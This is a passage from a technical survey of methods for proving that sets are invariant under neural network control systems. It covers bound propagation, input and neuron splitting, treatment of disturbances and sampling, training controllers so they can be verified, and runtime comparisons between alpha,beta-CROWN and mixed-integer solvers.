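1. It rewrites the plant as a list of simple equations, each containing one addition, one subtraction or one function of a single variable. For sin(x² + y − log z), the list has separate equations for the square, the logarithm, the sum, the difference and the sine.
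2. It turns each product into functions of one variable through xy = exp(log x + log y), after shifting and scaling x and y to make them positive.
3. It divides each curve into convex and concave regions and bounds each region by secants on one side and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible.
4. It moves each bound outwards by a small gap, so that rounding errors can't make the bound invalid.

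The resulting bounds use only sums, maxima and minima. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), the solver can treat the bounds like additional neurons. Sidrane and colleagues first tried Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, but found the mixed-integer version faster.

For −x³ with two segments on each side of 0, we can find the upper bound by hand. On [−1, 0] the curve is convex, and the best breakpoint is x = −0.577, where the curve's slope, −3x², equals the chord's slope, −1. On [0, 1] the curve is concave, and the tangents at the two ends, y = 0 and y = 2 − 3x, meet at x = 2/3. With the controller encoded exactly, the bound on x⁺ is 0.33, apart from the small gap. This is slightly worse than the single line's 0.3, because OVERT minimizes the area under the bound rather than the maximum for a particular facet. More segments would tighten the bound but need more binary variables.

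Sidrane and colleagues' pendulum has only one nonlinear term, the sine of the angle. They solve the differential equation with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant over a step of length Δτ, so the error in the sine's bounds is multiplied by Δτ in the next velocity. A shorter step reduces this error but doesn't necessarily make the check easier, because the state also moves less per step and a facet's margin can shrink in the same proportion.

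### Taylor models joined to CROWN

A Taylor model describes a function on a region as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. How useful the model is depends on how tight that interval is. For example, expanding −x³ to first order around 0 on the region [−1, 1] gives the polynomial 0 and the error interval [−1, 1], which is the same as bounding the function by the constants −1 and 1.

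*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* applies a first-order expansion to plants that consist of known equations plus a neural network that models what the equations miss. It bounds the remainder by ½ρᵀHρ, where ρ lists half the width of each variable's range and H bounds the absolute values of the second derivatives. It computes linear bounds for the network separately and adds the two results. For 3x − 0.8x³ on [−1, 1], the second derivative is at most 4.8 in absolute value, so the remainder bound is 2.4. This would raise the bound on x⁺ to 2.9, even if the controller were represented exactly. The remainder bound shrinks with the square of the box's width, so the expansion works best on small boxes.

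The method also replaces the state-dependent part with its range. This suits its purpose of searching over inputs, but would lose the cancellation between controller and plant when checking a given controller.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, keep the dependence on the state throughout. They note that a linear Taylor model is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds, so they make CROWN use the same slope for its lower and upper bounds. The controller's output is then also a Taylor model, which can be passed to the plant as input. They write that earlier tools usually converted the Taylor model to intervals before passing it to CROWN, which discards the dependence.

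The cubic example suits this form well because −x³ lies within 0.25 of −0.75x on all of S. In the controller, however, the restriction to parallel bounds forces α = 0.5 for both neurons, which loosens the bound on x⁺ from 1.45 to 1.55.

Shen and Chou's program bounded 100 steps of a swarm of six quadrotors (72 states) in about 0.2 seconds on a GPU. In the position variables, the computed sets averaged 1.37 times the size of the sets reached by 100,000 sampled trajectories. For a ten-joint arm with 40 states, the computed range of the hand was 1.75 to 1.96 times as wide as the sampled range. Both tests started from small boxes, so we can't infer from them how tight the bound on a single step from a large candidate set would be.

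### Disturbances

Suppose an unknown disturbance w pushes the plant at every step:

x⁺ = f(x, u) + Ew, with |wⱼ| ≤ ωⱼ for each j.

The set S must now contain every successor for every permitted w. Because w doesn't depend on x, the two maximizations separate, and the condition for the facet cᵀx ≤ d becomes

max over x in S of cᵀg(x) + Σⱼ |(cᵀE)ⱼ|·ωⱼ ≤ d,

where g is the closed loop without the disturbance. The sum is a fixed number for each facet, so the program for the maximum stays the same and only the limit becomes stricter.

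In the cubic example, S stays invariant under any disturbance up to 0.7. With the McCormick bound of 0.5, the check can certify invariance only for disturbances up to 0.5, because the looser enclosure uses up part of the margin.

The facet that limits the disturbance need not be the one with the smallest margin. For the octagon and the system that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, the facets |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1 have a margin of 0.1, and the diagonal facets have a margin of 0.141. A disturbance of up to ω in each state uses up to ω of the margin on the facets |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, and up to 2ω on the diagonal ones. The diagonal facets fail first, once ω exceeds about 0.07.

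Some uncertainties are not additive. If the actuator delivers between 90 and 110 percent of u, the plant model contains the product of u and an unknown gain, which needs McCormick bounds. If the sensor has an error e, the controller returns π(x + e), so the network's pre-activation bounds must cover the wider range of inputs. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) handles sensor errors by widening the box on which the network is bounded. In the cubic example, an error of up to 0.1 changes the control input by up to 0.25, so the largest successor rises from 0.3 to 0.55.

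### Learned plant models

An engineer without reliable equations may fit a network f̂ to measurements of the plant. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof about such an approximation doesn't carry over to the original plant. To carry it over, we need numbers εⱼ with

|fⱼ(x, π(x)) − f̂ⱼ(x, π(x))| ≤ εⱼ for every x in S.

The model error then acts like a disturbance, and each facet's left side grows by Σⱼ |cⱼ|·εⱼ.

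Finding valid values of εⱼ is difficult. If the true equations are known and the network only replaces them for convenience, a verifier can bound the difference f − f̂ over all of S. Measurements alone give the error only at the measured points, and extending it to all of S requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in S lies within r of a measured one, then the largest measured error plus Lr is a valid bound. With six or more state variables, keeping r small takes a very large number of measurements.

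Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics and suggest adding error bounds from conformal prediction. This method uses held-out data to set a bound that a new error of the same kind stays below with a chosen probability. The induction behind invariance requires a bound that holds at every state, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee. If the bound held with 99 percent probability at each step, independently, it would hold for 100 consecutive steps with only 37 percent probability. I would therefore report such a result as a probability over a stated number of steps, not as invariance.

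### What happens between samples

A digital controller usually holds the plant's input constant between samples, and the one-step check doesn't show where the state goes during that time.

Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show in *On Sampling Time and Invariance* that checking constraints only at sampling times can be misleading. For a mass on a line with position, velocity and acceleration each limited to ±10, they compute the largest controlled invariant set for sampling times of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The 1.5-second set contains the 0.5-second set, which wrongly suggests that reacting less often is safer. This happens because the slower model doesn't check for violations between its samples.

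For example, suppose the mass in that plant starts at position 9 with velocity 7 and brakes with acceleration −10. After one step of 1.5 seconds, its position is 8.25 and its velocity is −8, both within the limits. But 0.7 seconds into the step, its position was 11.45, which exceeds the limit.

We can bound how far the state moves within one sampling period δ. Let R be a region around S, and let Fᵢ be the largest rate at which xᵢ can change in R under any input the controller produces on S. If R extends at least δFᵢ beyond S in each direction, the state can't leave R before the next sample, and each xᵢ moves at most δFᵢ from its last sampled value. For the mass on a line with δ = 0.01 seconds, the velocity stays below 10.1, so the position moves by at most 0.101.

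The enlarged region must avoid the unsafe states but doesn't have to be invariant, because the state is back in S at the next sample. Song and colleagues derive their enlargement from bounds on the controller's output over S, but allow the user to drop it "empirically" when the sampling period is short enough. Dropping it may be reasonable in practice, but the proof then no longer covers the time between samples.

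Errors at the sampling instants need different treatment because they affect the successor state, so they belong in the facet conditions as a disturbance. Euler's method, for instance, misplaces the pendulum's angle by up to Δτ²/2 times its greatest angular acceleration. Schutz and colleagues combine model and discretization errors into one disturbance that grows while the input is held and returns to zero with each new measurement.

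Shen and Chou avoid the separate bound by enclosing the continuous motion. They divide each control interval into short steps, treat the held input as an extra constant state, and compute a Taylor model for each step. To prove that the model's interval is wide enough, they guess an interval, insert it into the integral form of the differential equation, and check that the result lies inside the guess. If it doesn't, they widen the guess and try again. An invariance check would require the set at the end of the control interval to lie in S and all the sets before it to avoid the unsafe states.

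Two other approaches account for the time between samples in the proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes the loop in a logic for programs that contain differential equations. The motion in its model may stop at any moment up to the end of the sampling period, so a safety proof has to cover all those moments. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds how much a barrier condition can change while the input is held, so that the controller can allow for the change.

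### Checking the faces in continuous time

If the controller acts continuously, Nagumo's theorem makes it enough to check the boundary. For a box with limits aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ, the conditions are

ẋᵢ ≥ 0 wherever xᵢ = aᵢ, and ẋᵢ ≤ 0 wherever xᵢ = bᵢ,

where ẋᵢ is the rate of change of xᵢ. There are 2n conditions, as in discrete time, but each concerns one face of the box instead of the whole box. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound ẋᵢ on each face, using CROWN for the controller and allowing for every permitted disturbance. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, a mixed-integer program on each face gives the exact extremes, and the test then fails only if the box isn't invariant.

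The method was tested on two vehicles, one following the other, with eight states in all. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. Checking one parallelotope took 0.38 seconds. Moving its sides according to the computed bounds then produced 93 nested invariant sets in about 40 seconds.

Checking only the faces can also make the bounds tighter. The right-hand side of the cubic example, treated as a continuous-time plant, gives ẋ = 3x − 0.8x³ + u with u = −2.5x. The faces of [−1, 1] are the points −1 and 1, where neither the cube nor the neurons need a relaxation. The rate is exactly 0.3 at −1 and −0.3 at 1, so both point inwards. With more states, the remaining states still vary over each face, and the relaxation errors return.

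The test assumes that the input is always computed from the current state. A digital controller computes it from the last sample, and we can treat the difference between that sample and the current state as a sensor error e. At x = 1 the rate is then −0.3 − 2.5e, which stays negative as long as |e| is below 0.12. While the current and sampled states both lie in S, the state changes at a rate of at most 4.7. With a sampling period of 0.025 seconds, |e| is therefore at most 0.1175, so the state stays in [−1, 1] at all times, including between samples.

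## Splitting, tightening and retraining when the bounds are inconclusive

When the upper bound for a facet exceeds its limit, either some state leaves the set or the bound is too loose. α,β-CROWN first tries the methods that need the least computation to determine which, so in the pipeline of Li and colleagues it starts splitting only after running a gradient search and computing a single bound on the whole set.

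### Searching for a real violation

For the facet cᵀx ≤ d, the search moves each state along the gradient of cᵀg(x) − d, a quantity that is positive exactly where the successor violates the facet. In the variant with x⁺ = 1.1x, the gradient for the facet x ≤ 1 is 1.1 everywhere. With a step size of 0.3, a search that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.53, then 0.86, then 1.19, which it clips to 1, the edge of S. The state x = 1 is a witness, and the search reaches it from any starting point.

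Gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum that does not violate invariance. If the output weights of the running example are changed to −2.1 and 4.1, then x⁺ = 0.9x for positive x and x⁺ = −1.1x for negative x. Searches that start above 0 all end at 1, whose successor, 0.9, is inside the set. Only searches that start below 0 reach −1, whose successor, 1.1, is outside it. This is why the tool starts from a large batch of states, and why a search that finds no violation does not prove that the set is invariant.

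### Cutting the set into pieces

If the search finds no witness and the first bound is inconclusive, the program uses input splitting, cutting the box in two and bounding each half. On a smaller box, fewer neurons are unstable, and the lines that bound the remaining unstable neurons are closer to the ReLU. The bound for the whole set is the largest of the bounds for its pieces.

In the running example, one cut at x = 0 fixes the state of both neurons on each side. On [0, 1] the first is on and the second is off, so the backward pass gives exactly 0.5x, with a maximum of 0.5. On [−1, 0] the first is off and the second is on, and the backward pass again gives exactly 0.5x, with a maximum of 0. The cut lowers the linear bound from 1.25 to the true maximum of 0.5.

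Interval bounds need far more cuts because they still treat 3x and the controller's output as independent. On a piece from a to b, the bound is 3b − 2.5a, which equals 0.5b plus 2.5 times the width of the piece. It is largest on the piece that ends at 1, where it equals 0.5 plus 2.5 times the width. The bound falls to 1 when the width is 0.2, which takes ten equal pieces.

| Equal pieces of [−1, 1] | Interval bound on x⁺ | Linear bound on x⁺ (best slope) |
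|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A program that halves only the pieces that fail needs eight pieces for this facet instead of ten. It can leave [−1, −0.5] whole but has to cut the region near 1 into pieces of width 0.125.

The cut at 0 hit the controller's kink only because the kink lies at the midpoint of S, but splitting can work without hitting the kink. For example, the set [−1, 1.2] is also invariant, but the best linear bound over the whole interval is 1.36, above the limit of 1.2. Cutting at the midpoint, 0.1, leaves the kink inside the left half, [−1, 0.1]. The bound there is still only 0.23, because the smallest input to neuron 2 is now −0.1 instead of −1.2, which brings the neuron's upper line much closer to its true output at the kink. The bound on the right half is 0.6, so the set passes.

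Input splitting also tightens the bounds on a nonlinear plant. For the cubic plant, x⁺ = 3x − 0.8x³ + u, the relaxed controller and the sloping line for the cube gave an upper bound of 1.45 on x⁺. The set passes after one cut at 0, which makes the controller's relaxation exact on both halves. On [0, 1], −x³ is at most 0, so x⁺ is at most 0.5. On [−1, 0], −x³ lies below the secant −x, so x⁺ is at most −0.3x, which is at most 0.3.

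Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of unsettled boxes. It takes a batch, bounds every box, discards those that pass, splits each of the rest in two and returns the halves to the list. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The algorithm also repeats the gradient search inside the smaller boxes, where a violation the first search missed may be easier to find.

### Choosing which state to cut

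With several states, the program has to choose which state's range to cut each time. The longest-edge rule cuts the state with the widest range. The sensitivity rule uses the linear bound aᵀx + b that the backward pass has just computed, and cuts the state with the largest |aᵢ| times the width of its range. If one state has a range of width 4 and a coefficient of 0.1, and another has a range of width 1 and a coefficient of 3, the longest-edge rule cuts the first and the sensitivity rule cuts the second.

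Li and colleagues often prefer the sensitivity rule but note that it doesn't always do better. A state's coefficient measures how steeply the bound rises with that state, not how loose the bound is. Suppose the running example has a second state x₂, also between −1 and 1, that adds 0.1x₂ to the successor of the first. With the best slope for neuron 1, the bound is 1.25 + 0.1x₂, whose maximum is 1.35. The coefficient of x₁ is zero, so the rule cuts x₂. The bound on the upper half stays at 1.35, because x₂ enters linearly and there is no error for the cut to remove. Cutting x₁ at 0 would have reduced the bound to 0.6.

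If the slope stayed at its best value, the rule would keep cutting x₂ forever. With CROWN's own slope of 1, the coefficient of x₁ is −0.75 and the rule picks the right state. Occasionally cutting the longest edge is a simple safeguard because it ensures that every state's range eventually shrinks.

### Why the number of pieces explodes

Splitting the range of each of n state variables into ten pieces gives 10ⁿ boxes. A pendulum with two states needs 100 boxes, and an aircraft model with six needs a million, which a GPU can process in under a hundred batches of tens of thousands. A system with twelve states needs a trillion. Splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive reduces the number, but not by much if the bounds are loose everywhere.

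The margin matters as much as the dimension. With output weights −2.1 and 2.1, the running example becomes x⁺ = 0.9x and its margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Interval bounds then need 42 equal pieces, while linear bounds still need only one cut, at 0. In six dimensions, 42 pieces along each axis would make 5.5 billion boxes.

For smooth plant terms, the error of an interval bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, while the error of a well-chosen linear bound shrinks in proportion to the square of the width. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 100 pieces per state with interval bounds and about ten with linear bounds. With six states, that means about a trillion boxes for interval bounds and a million for linear bounds. Tightening the bounds before splitting is therefore more useful when the plant has more states.

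### When a successor touches the boundary

If every facet has a positive margin and the error of the bounds shrinks to zero with the size of the boxes, splitting eventually proves that S is invariant. Splitting also ends if some successor lies strictly outside S, provided that the search tests at least one state in every box. By continuity, all states near the one with that successor also have successors outside S, so the search eventually tests one of them.

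The process may never end if the largest successor lies exactly on the boundary. With weights −2 and 2, the running example becomes x⁺ = x. On the piece [1 − h, 1], the interval bound is 3 − 2(1 − h) = 1 + 2h, which exceeds 1 for every h > 0. The gradient search finds the state 1, but its successor is also 1, which isn't a violation.

After the split at 0, linear bounds give exactly 1, which proves x⁺ ≤ 1 but not the strict inequality that α,β-CROWN requires. The tool would keep splitting the piece that ends at 1 until it timed out, then report "unknown". A margin smaller than the rounding error has the same effect. A slightly different candidate set sometimes has a positive margin, but for x⁺ = x every interval has a margin of zero.

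### Cutting neurons instead of states

A program can also split a problem by fixing an unstable neuron on in one part and off in the other, as a mixed-integer solver does when it branches on a binary variable. Both parts then represent the neuron exactly. Fixing the neuron also restricts the states, since it can only be on where its input is at least 0, but a plain backward pass ignores that restriction.

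In the running example, fixing neuron 1 on gives the bound 1.25 − 0.75x, as in the mixed-integer search. The neuron is on only for x ≥ 0, where this bound is at most 1.25. A backward pass that still maximizes over all of [−1, 1] returns 2.0, at x = −1, which is worse than the bound of 1.25 before the split.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) brings the restriction back through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, the term βx is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound leaves a valid upper bound:

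1.25 + (β − 0.75)x.

With β = 0.75, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is 1.25 on the whole interval. In general, the method adds β times the neuron's input if the neuron is on and subtracts it if the neuron is off. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can tune the multipliers together with the slopes α and stop at any time.

With a single state, the program could have shrunk the interval to [0, 1]. With several states, a first-layer neuron's input is a weighted sum of them, and requiring it to be at least 0 cuts the box along a slanted plane. The remaining piece isn't a box, so the maximum over it has no simple formula. The multiplier avoids this problem because the maximization still runs over the original box.

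Earlier verifiers handled these restrictions by solving a linear program for each part. In 2021, *Beta-CROWN* was close to a thousand times faster than these linear-programming methods and at least three times faster than the winners of the 2020 verification competition.

The choice of neuron matters as much here as in the mixed-integer search, where starting with neuron 2 settled the facet at once. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN's default rule, which ranks the neurons by a quick estimate of how much splitting each one would improve the bounds, then computes actual bounds for the top few and splits the neuron with the best result.

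Input splitting is the better choice for most controllers with only a few states. Cutting each of six states into eight pieces gives 262,144 boxes, as many parts as fixing 18 neurons can produce. Each box is smaller in every direction, which tightens the bounds on all the neurons and on the plant's nonlinear terms. Neuron splitting makes more sense if the network has many inputs, such as the pixels of a camera image. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would give 2^784 boxes, but the number of neurons that matter may be modest. With a linear plant, neuron splitting is also guaranteed to finish, because no relaxation remains once every neuron is fixed.

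### Splitting the plant and the controller together

Akinwande and colleagues combine both kinds of split in a program called CLIPPER. It starts by enclosing each nonlinear function of the plant between upper and lower values at the points of a grid. Bound propagation needs a single linear function over a whole box, so the program chooses a slope a and then the smallest offset that keeps the function above all the upper values:

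b = the maximum of U(p) − aᵀp over all grid points p,

where U(p) is the upper value at p. The lower bound works the same way. Every slope is valid, so gradient descent can choose it, as it does for the ReLUs. Cutting a box along a grid line allows each half to have its own offset, so a cut never loosens the enclosure.

CLIPPER bounds several time steps of the closed loop in one graph. It computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each state and neuron, then splits the one with the largest gradient. It may split a state at any time step, not just the first.

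CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, in which the closed loop must reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both, within 10 to 50 steps. It certified six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that don't. The two it couldn't solve were a quadrotor with 12 states and a docking spacecraft with four states, and none of the other tools solved those either. The table compares running times on the four problems that the two mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, support. CORA represents sets by zonotopes and their generalizations.

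| Problem | States | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (ACC) | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 111 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 984 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 13.3 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |

CLIPPER was between 3.5 and about 1,400 times faster than the mixed-integer tools on these problems. CORA solved eight of the 12 and produced the tightest final set on six of them, while CLIPPER produced the tightest on two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's looser sets to its use of boxes, which fit badly when the motion rotates the set.

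An invariance check fits their format if the horizon is a single step and every state outside S counts as unsafe at step 1, but they didn't run one. With 96 pieces, cutting states at later time steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25 percent longer. This improvement wouldn't help a one-step check, which has no intermediate states to cut.

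Their comparison of plant enclosures is more relevant. On the unicycle, CROWN's own bounds on the sines, cosines and products gave a set 3.3 times smaller than the grid enclosure did, but took seven times as long. The best choice for an invariance check therefore depends on the margin. If it is wide, the check may pass at once with the faster grid enclosure, but if it is narrow, CROWN's tighter bounds may avoid many splits.

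### Using a false witness to choose which neurons to make exact

A hybrid solver can pass the hard cases to a mixed-integer program that encodes only a few neurons exactly, instead of splitting further. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* uses exact constraints only when the relaxation is inconclusive. This step can confirm a real violation or rule one out. If it does neither, the solver splits the region or fixes a neuron.

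*Incremental Certificate Learning* also reuses facts proved in one part of the search in the rest of it. For instance, if one neuron has the input x − 0.5 and another has −x, they can never both be on, so the solver can discard that combination throughout the search. The paper proves that the design is sound but reports no experiments.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* chooses the neurons by solving the linear relaxation once and examining the solution, which is usually a spurious counterexample. It scores each neuron in the last hidden layer by the difference between its relaxed output and its true output for the same input, multiplied by the neuron's weight in the objective. For neurons in earlier layers, it follows the effect of correcting the output forward through the network.

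In the running example, the relaxed solution is x = 0 with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.5. The true outputs are both 0, so neuron 1 scores 0 and neuron 2 scores 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Making neuron 2 exact lowers the bound from 1.25 to 0.5, an improvement of 0.75. The paper proves that a neuron's score is at least the improvement from making that neuron alone exact, so if the score is zero, doing so would not improve the bound. An older rule, which multiplies the size of the weight by the width u − l, gives both neurons the same score of 5.

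On one layer of a large image classifier, the new score matched the older rule's accuracy with four exact neurons instead of 24. But the scores are a poor guide to the order of branching. With 45 exact neurons, Gurobi took 252 seconds when it chose its own order and 448 when it had to follow the scores. This is because the scores describe only one relaxed solution, and the order should change from branch to branch.

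The full hybrid method runs α,β-CROWN with a time limit of 10 or 30 seconds per image, then bounds the undecided cases layer by layer with small mixed-integer programs. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, raising the time limit of α,β-CROWN alone from 10 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of undecided images only from 57 to 50 percent. The hybrid method left 13 percent undecided and took 46 seconds per image on average. Across six hard networks, it left 8 to 15 percent undecided, compared with 20 to 58 percent for α,β-CROWN with the long limit.

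These networks are image classifiers, whose inputs have too many dimensions to split. The input of a controller with four states can be split, so the hybrid method's advantage may well be smaller there. The method looks most promising for controllers with many states, where splitting produces too many boxes and a full mixed-integer program has too many binary variables.

### Training the controller to pass a loose check

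An engineer who can still change the controller can also train it so that the relaxed check passes. A linear bound is differentiable in the network's weights, so training can lower it by gradient descent like any other loss.

Training to lower a loose bound can make the true largest successor bigger, as the running example shows. With output weights −w and w, for w between 2 and 6, the best linear bound is w/2. Training that changes only w to lower this bound moves w from 2.5 to 2. The bound falls from 1.25 to 1 and the set passes, but the closed loop is now x⁺ = x, and the true largest successor has risen from 0.5 to 1, which leaves no margin. If the training first splits the interval at 0, the bounds are exact and it moves w to 3 instead, where every state goes to 0 in one step.

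Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, run CROWN in every training iteration. From a box of initial states, they compute a box that contains all successors, then a box for the step after that, and so on. The loss rewards reaching a goal and avoiding obstacles, and separate terms penalize the volume of the boxes and any change from one box to the next late in the trajectory.

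For a unicycle with a three-dimensional state, they applied the last term from step 22 onwards with a weight of 100. After 16,400 epochs, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. CROWN had computed the step 23 box to contain all successors of the step 22 box, so the step 22 box is invariant, and no splitting was needed to prove it. This box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide in position, while the goal region is a square 1 unit wide, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

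Training with a weight of 4 instead of 0.05 on the volume term made the computed boxes much tighter and the controller easier to verify, while sampled trajectories looked almost the same. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that such training could reduce the need for splitting in general, but they leave this for future work. They also point out that penalties alone guarantee nothing, so the finished controller still has to pass the check.

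Harapanahalli and Coogan train controllers in continuous time to make polytopes invariant instead of boxes. Some plants have no invariant box under any controller. For a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, no controller makes the box [−1, 1]² invariant, because the position is increasing at the corner (1, 1). Adding the constraints −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 removes that corner. On the face x₁ = 1, the velocity is then at most 0, so the position can't increase.

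*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) turns each pair of opposite facets into a coordinate of a larger system, where the polytope is a slice through a box. The method shrinks each face of the box using relations between the coordinates, such as y₃ = y₁ + y₂, and then bounds the motion on it. The training loss adds up the amounts by which the motion fails to point inwards, plus a small margin. The larger system can represent the original one in many ways, so training also searches for the representation that gives the tightest bounds. Training stops when every face passes, and the bounds from the last iteration prove that the polytope is invariant.

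Harapanahalli and Coogan's training took 11 seconds, after 139 seconds of compilation, on a segway with three states and 2 percent uncertainty in each of its 11 parameters. FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of a Lyapunov function's sublevel set, took 2,758 seconds. But their certified set had a volume of 0.00152, about a hundredth of FI-ODE's 0.158. They suspect this is because their polytope stays fixed, while FI-ODE can shape its set during training.

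The second test was a platoon of vehicles that share one ReLU network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For four vehicles, with eight states in total, training took 7 seconds. For 28 vehicles, with 56 states, it took 1,040 seconds, plus 478 for compilation. Splitting the range of each of the 56 states in two would give 2^56 boxes, about 7 × 10^16. This check needs only 168 bounds, one for each face. But the platoon is a favourable case, because each vehicle's controller has only six inputs however many vehicles there are.

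## Runtime and false failures of exact and relaxed checks

Mixed-integer solvers and bound propagation with splitting can both certify most invariant sets if given unlimited time. In practice time is limited, so the useful measures are how long each method takes and how many invariant sets it fails to certify.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Both methods should check the same controllers, candidate sets and plant, on hardware of equal cost and with the same time limit. The choice of test cases can favour one method, since polytopes that aren't boxes suit mixed-integer solvers and nonlinear plants suit α,β-CROWN.

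Equal hardware is harder to arrange, because mixed-integer solvers run on ordinary processors and bound propagators run best on GPUs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, lets each team choose between rented machines of equal cost. Under the 2026 rules, one machine has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and another has 32 virtual processors and a GPU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organizers also measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust its time limits to account for it.

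A checker's false-failure rate is the share of known invariant sets that it doesn't certify. Sets that aren't invariant are excluded, because rejecting them is correct. The method used to prove which sets are invariant can bias the rate. If a mixed-integer solver supplies all the proofs within the time limit used in the test, its own false-failure rate is zero by construction. A fairer test set contains every candidate that either mixed-integer programming or bound propagation can prove invariant with a much longer limit, plus some sets that are invariant by design.

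In the running example, the set is invariant by design under every controller with output weights −w and w, for w between 2 and 4. Suppose the test set contains many of these controllers, with w spread evenly over that range. With interval bounds on pieces of width h, the result depends only on the piece that ends at 1. The bounds on its successors are 3(1 − h) − w and 3 − w(1 − h), so for small h the check passes when 2/(1 − h) ≤ w ≤ 4 − 3h.

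| Check | Values of w it certifies | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, no cut | only 2 | practically 100% |
| Intervals, 10 pieces | 2.5 to 3.4 | 55% |
| Intervals, 20 pieces | 2.22 to 3.7 | 26% |
| Intervals, 100 pieces | 2.04 to 3.94 | 5% |
| Linear bounds, one cut at 0 | 2 to 4 | 0% |
| Mixed-integer program | 2 to 4 | 0% |

With ten pieces, interval bounds wrongly reject only controllers with margins below 0.6. A false-failure rate therefore depends on the time allowed and the margins in the test set, and it means little unless a study reports both.

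A study should also record why a checker didn't certify a set. If a single pass of bound propagation fails on an invariant set, the cause is a loose bound. If a mixed-integer solver with an exact encoding fails, it has usually run out of time. For programs that split, the two causes overlap, because loose bounds lead to more splits, which take more time. The upper bound at the time limit helps to tell the causes apart. If a facet's limit is 1, a bound of 1.05 suggests that a little more time would be enough, while a bound of 4 suggests that the method needs tighter relaxations.

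Some checks reject invariant sets because they require more than invariance. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, the plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u and the controller u = −x. Each step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the square [−1, 1]² is invariant. Earlier methods, using V(x) = x₁² + x₂², accept only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the square, which is the unit disc and covers 79 percent of the square's area. A more exact solver wouldn't help, because the loss comes from requiring a sublevel set of V.

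### α,β-CROWN against a mixed-integer verifier

Yang and colleagues also came closest to a direct comparison, by timing α,β-CROWN on controllers and Lyapunov functions that had been trained with a mixed-integer method. That method comes from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023), which builds on *Lyapunov-Stable Neural-Network Control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021). Dai and colleagues trained ReLU controllers together with Lyapunov functions and checked both with a mixed-integer solver, but their method needs a piecewise linear plant model, such as a ReLU network. Wu and colleagues added guaranteed bounds on the plant so that the solver could handle other nonlinear systems. The times below are for the 2023 method, since Yang and colleagues give none for the 2021 one.

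| System | States | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s | 0.7 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s | 1.1 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s | 3.5 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s | 8.9 |

The two methods are about equally fast with two states. On the two-state pendulum, most of α,β-CROWN's runtime is start-up. α,β-CROWN's speed advantage grows with the number of states.

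The PVTOL ratio of 8.9 comes from timing two incomplete proofs. Wu and colleagues meant to check every state in the box [−1, 1]⁶ except a small cube around the equilibrium, in which all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code skipped every state in which at least one variable was below 0.1 in absolute value, which left only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, of the box. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same reduced region to make the timing fair. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, it could no longer finish training a PVTOL controller.

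Wu and colleagues require V to decrease on the whole region, while Yang and colleagues require it only inside the sublevel set, so part of the difference in time may come from the condition rather than the solver. They also don't say what hardware either program used, so the ratios can't show how much of the advantage comes from the GPU.

Both conditions require more than invariance. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the decrease condition has no slack. An invariance-only check might therefore be faster with either method.

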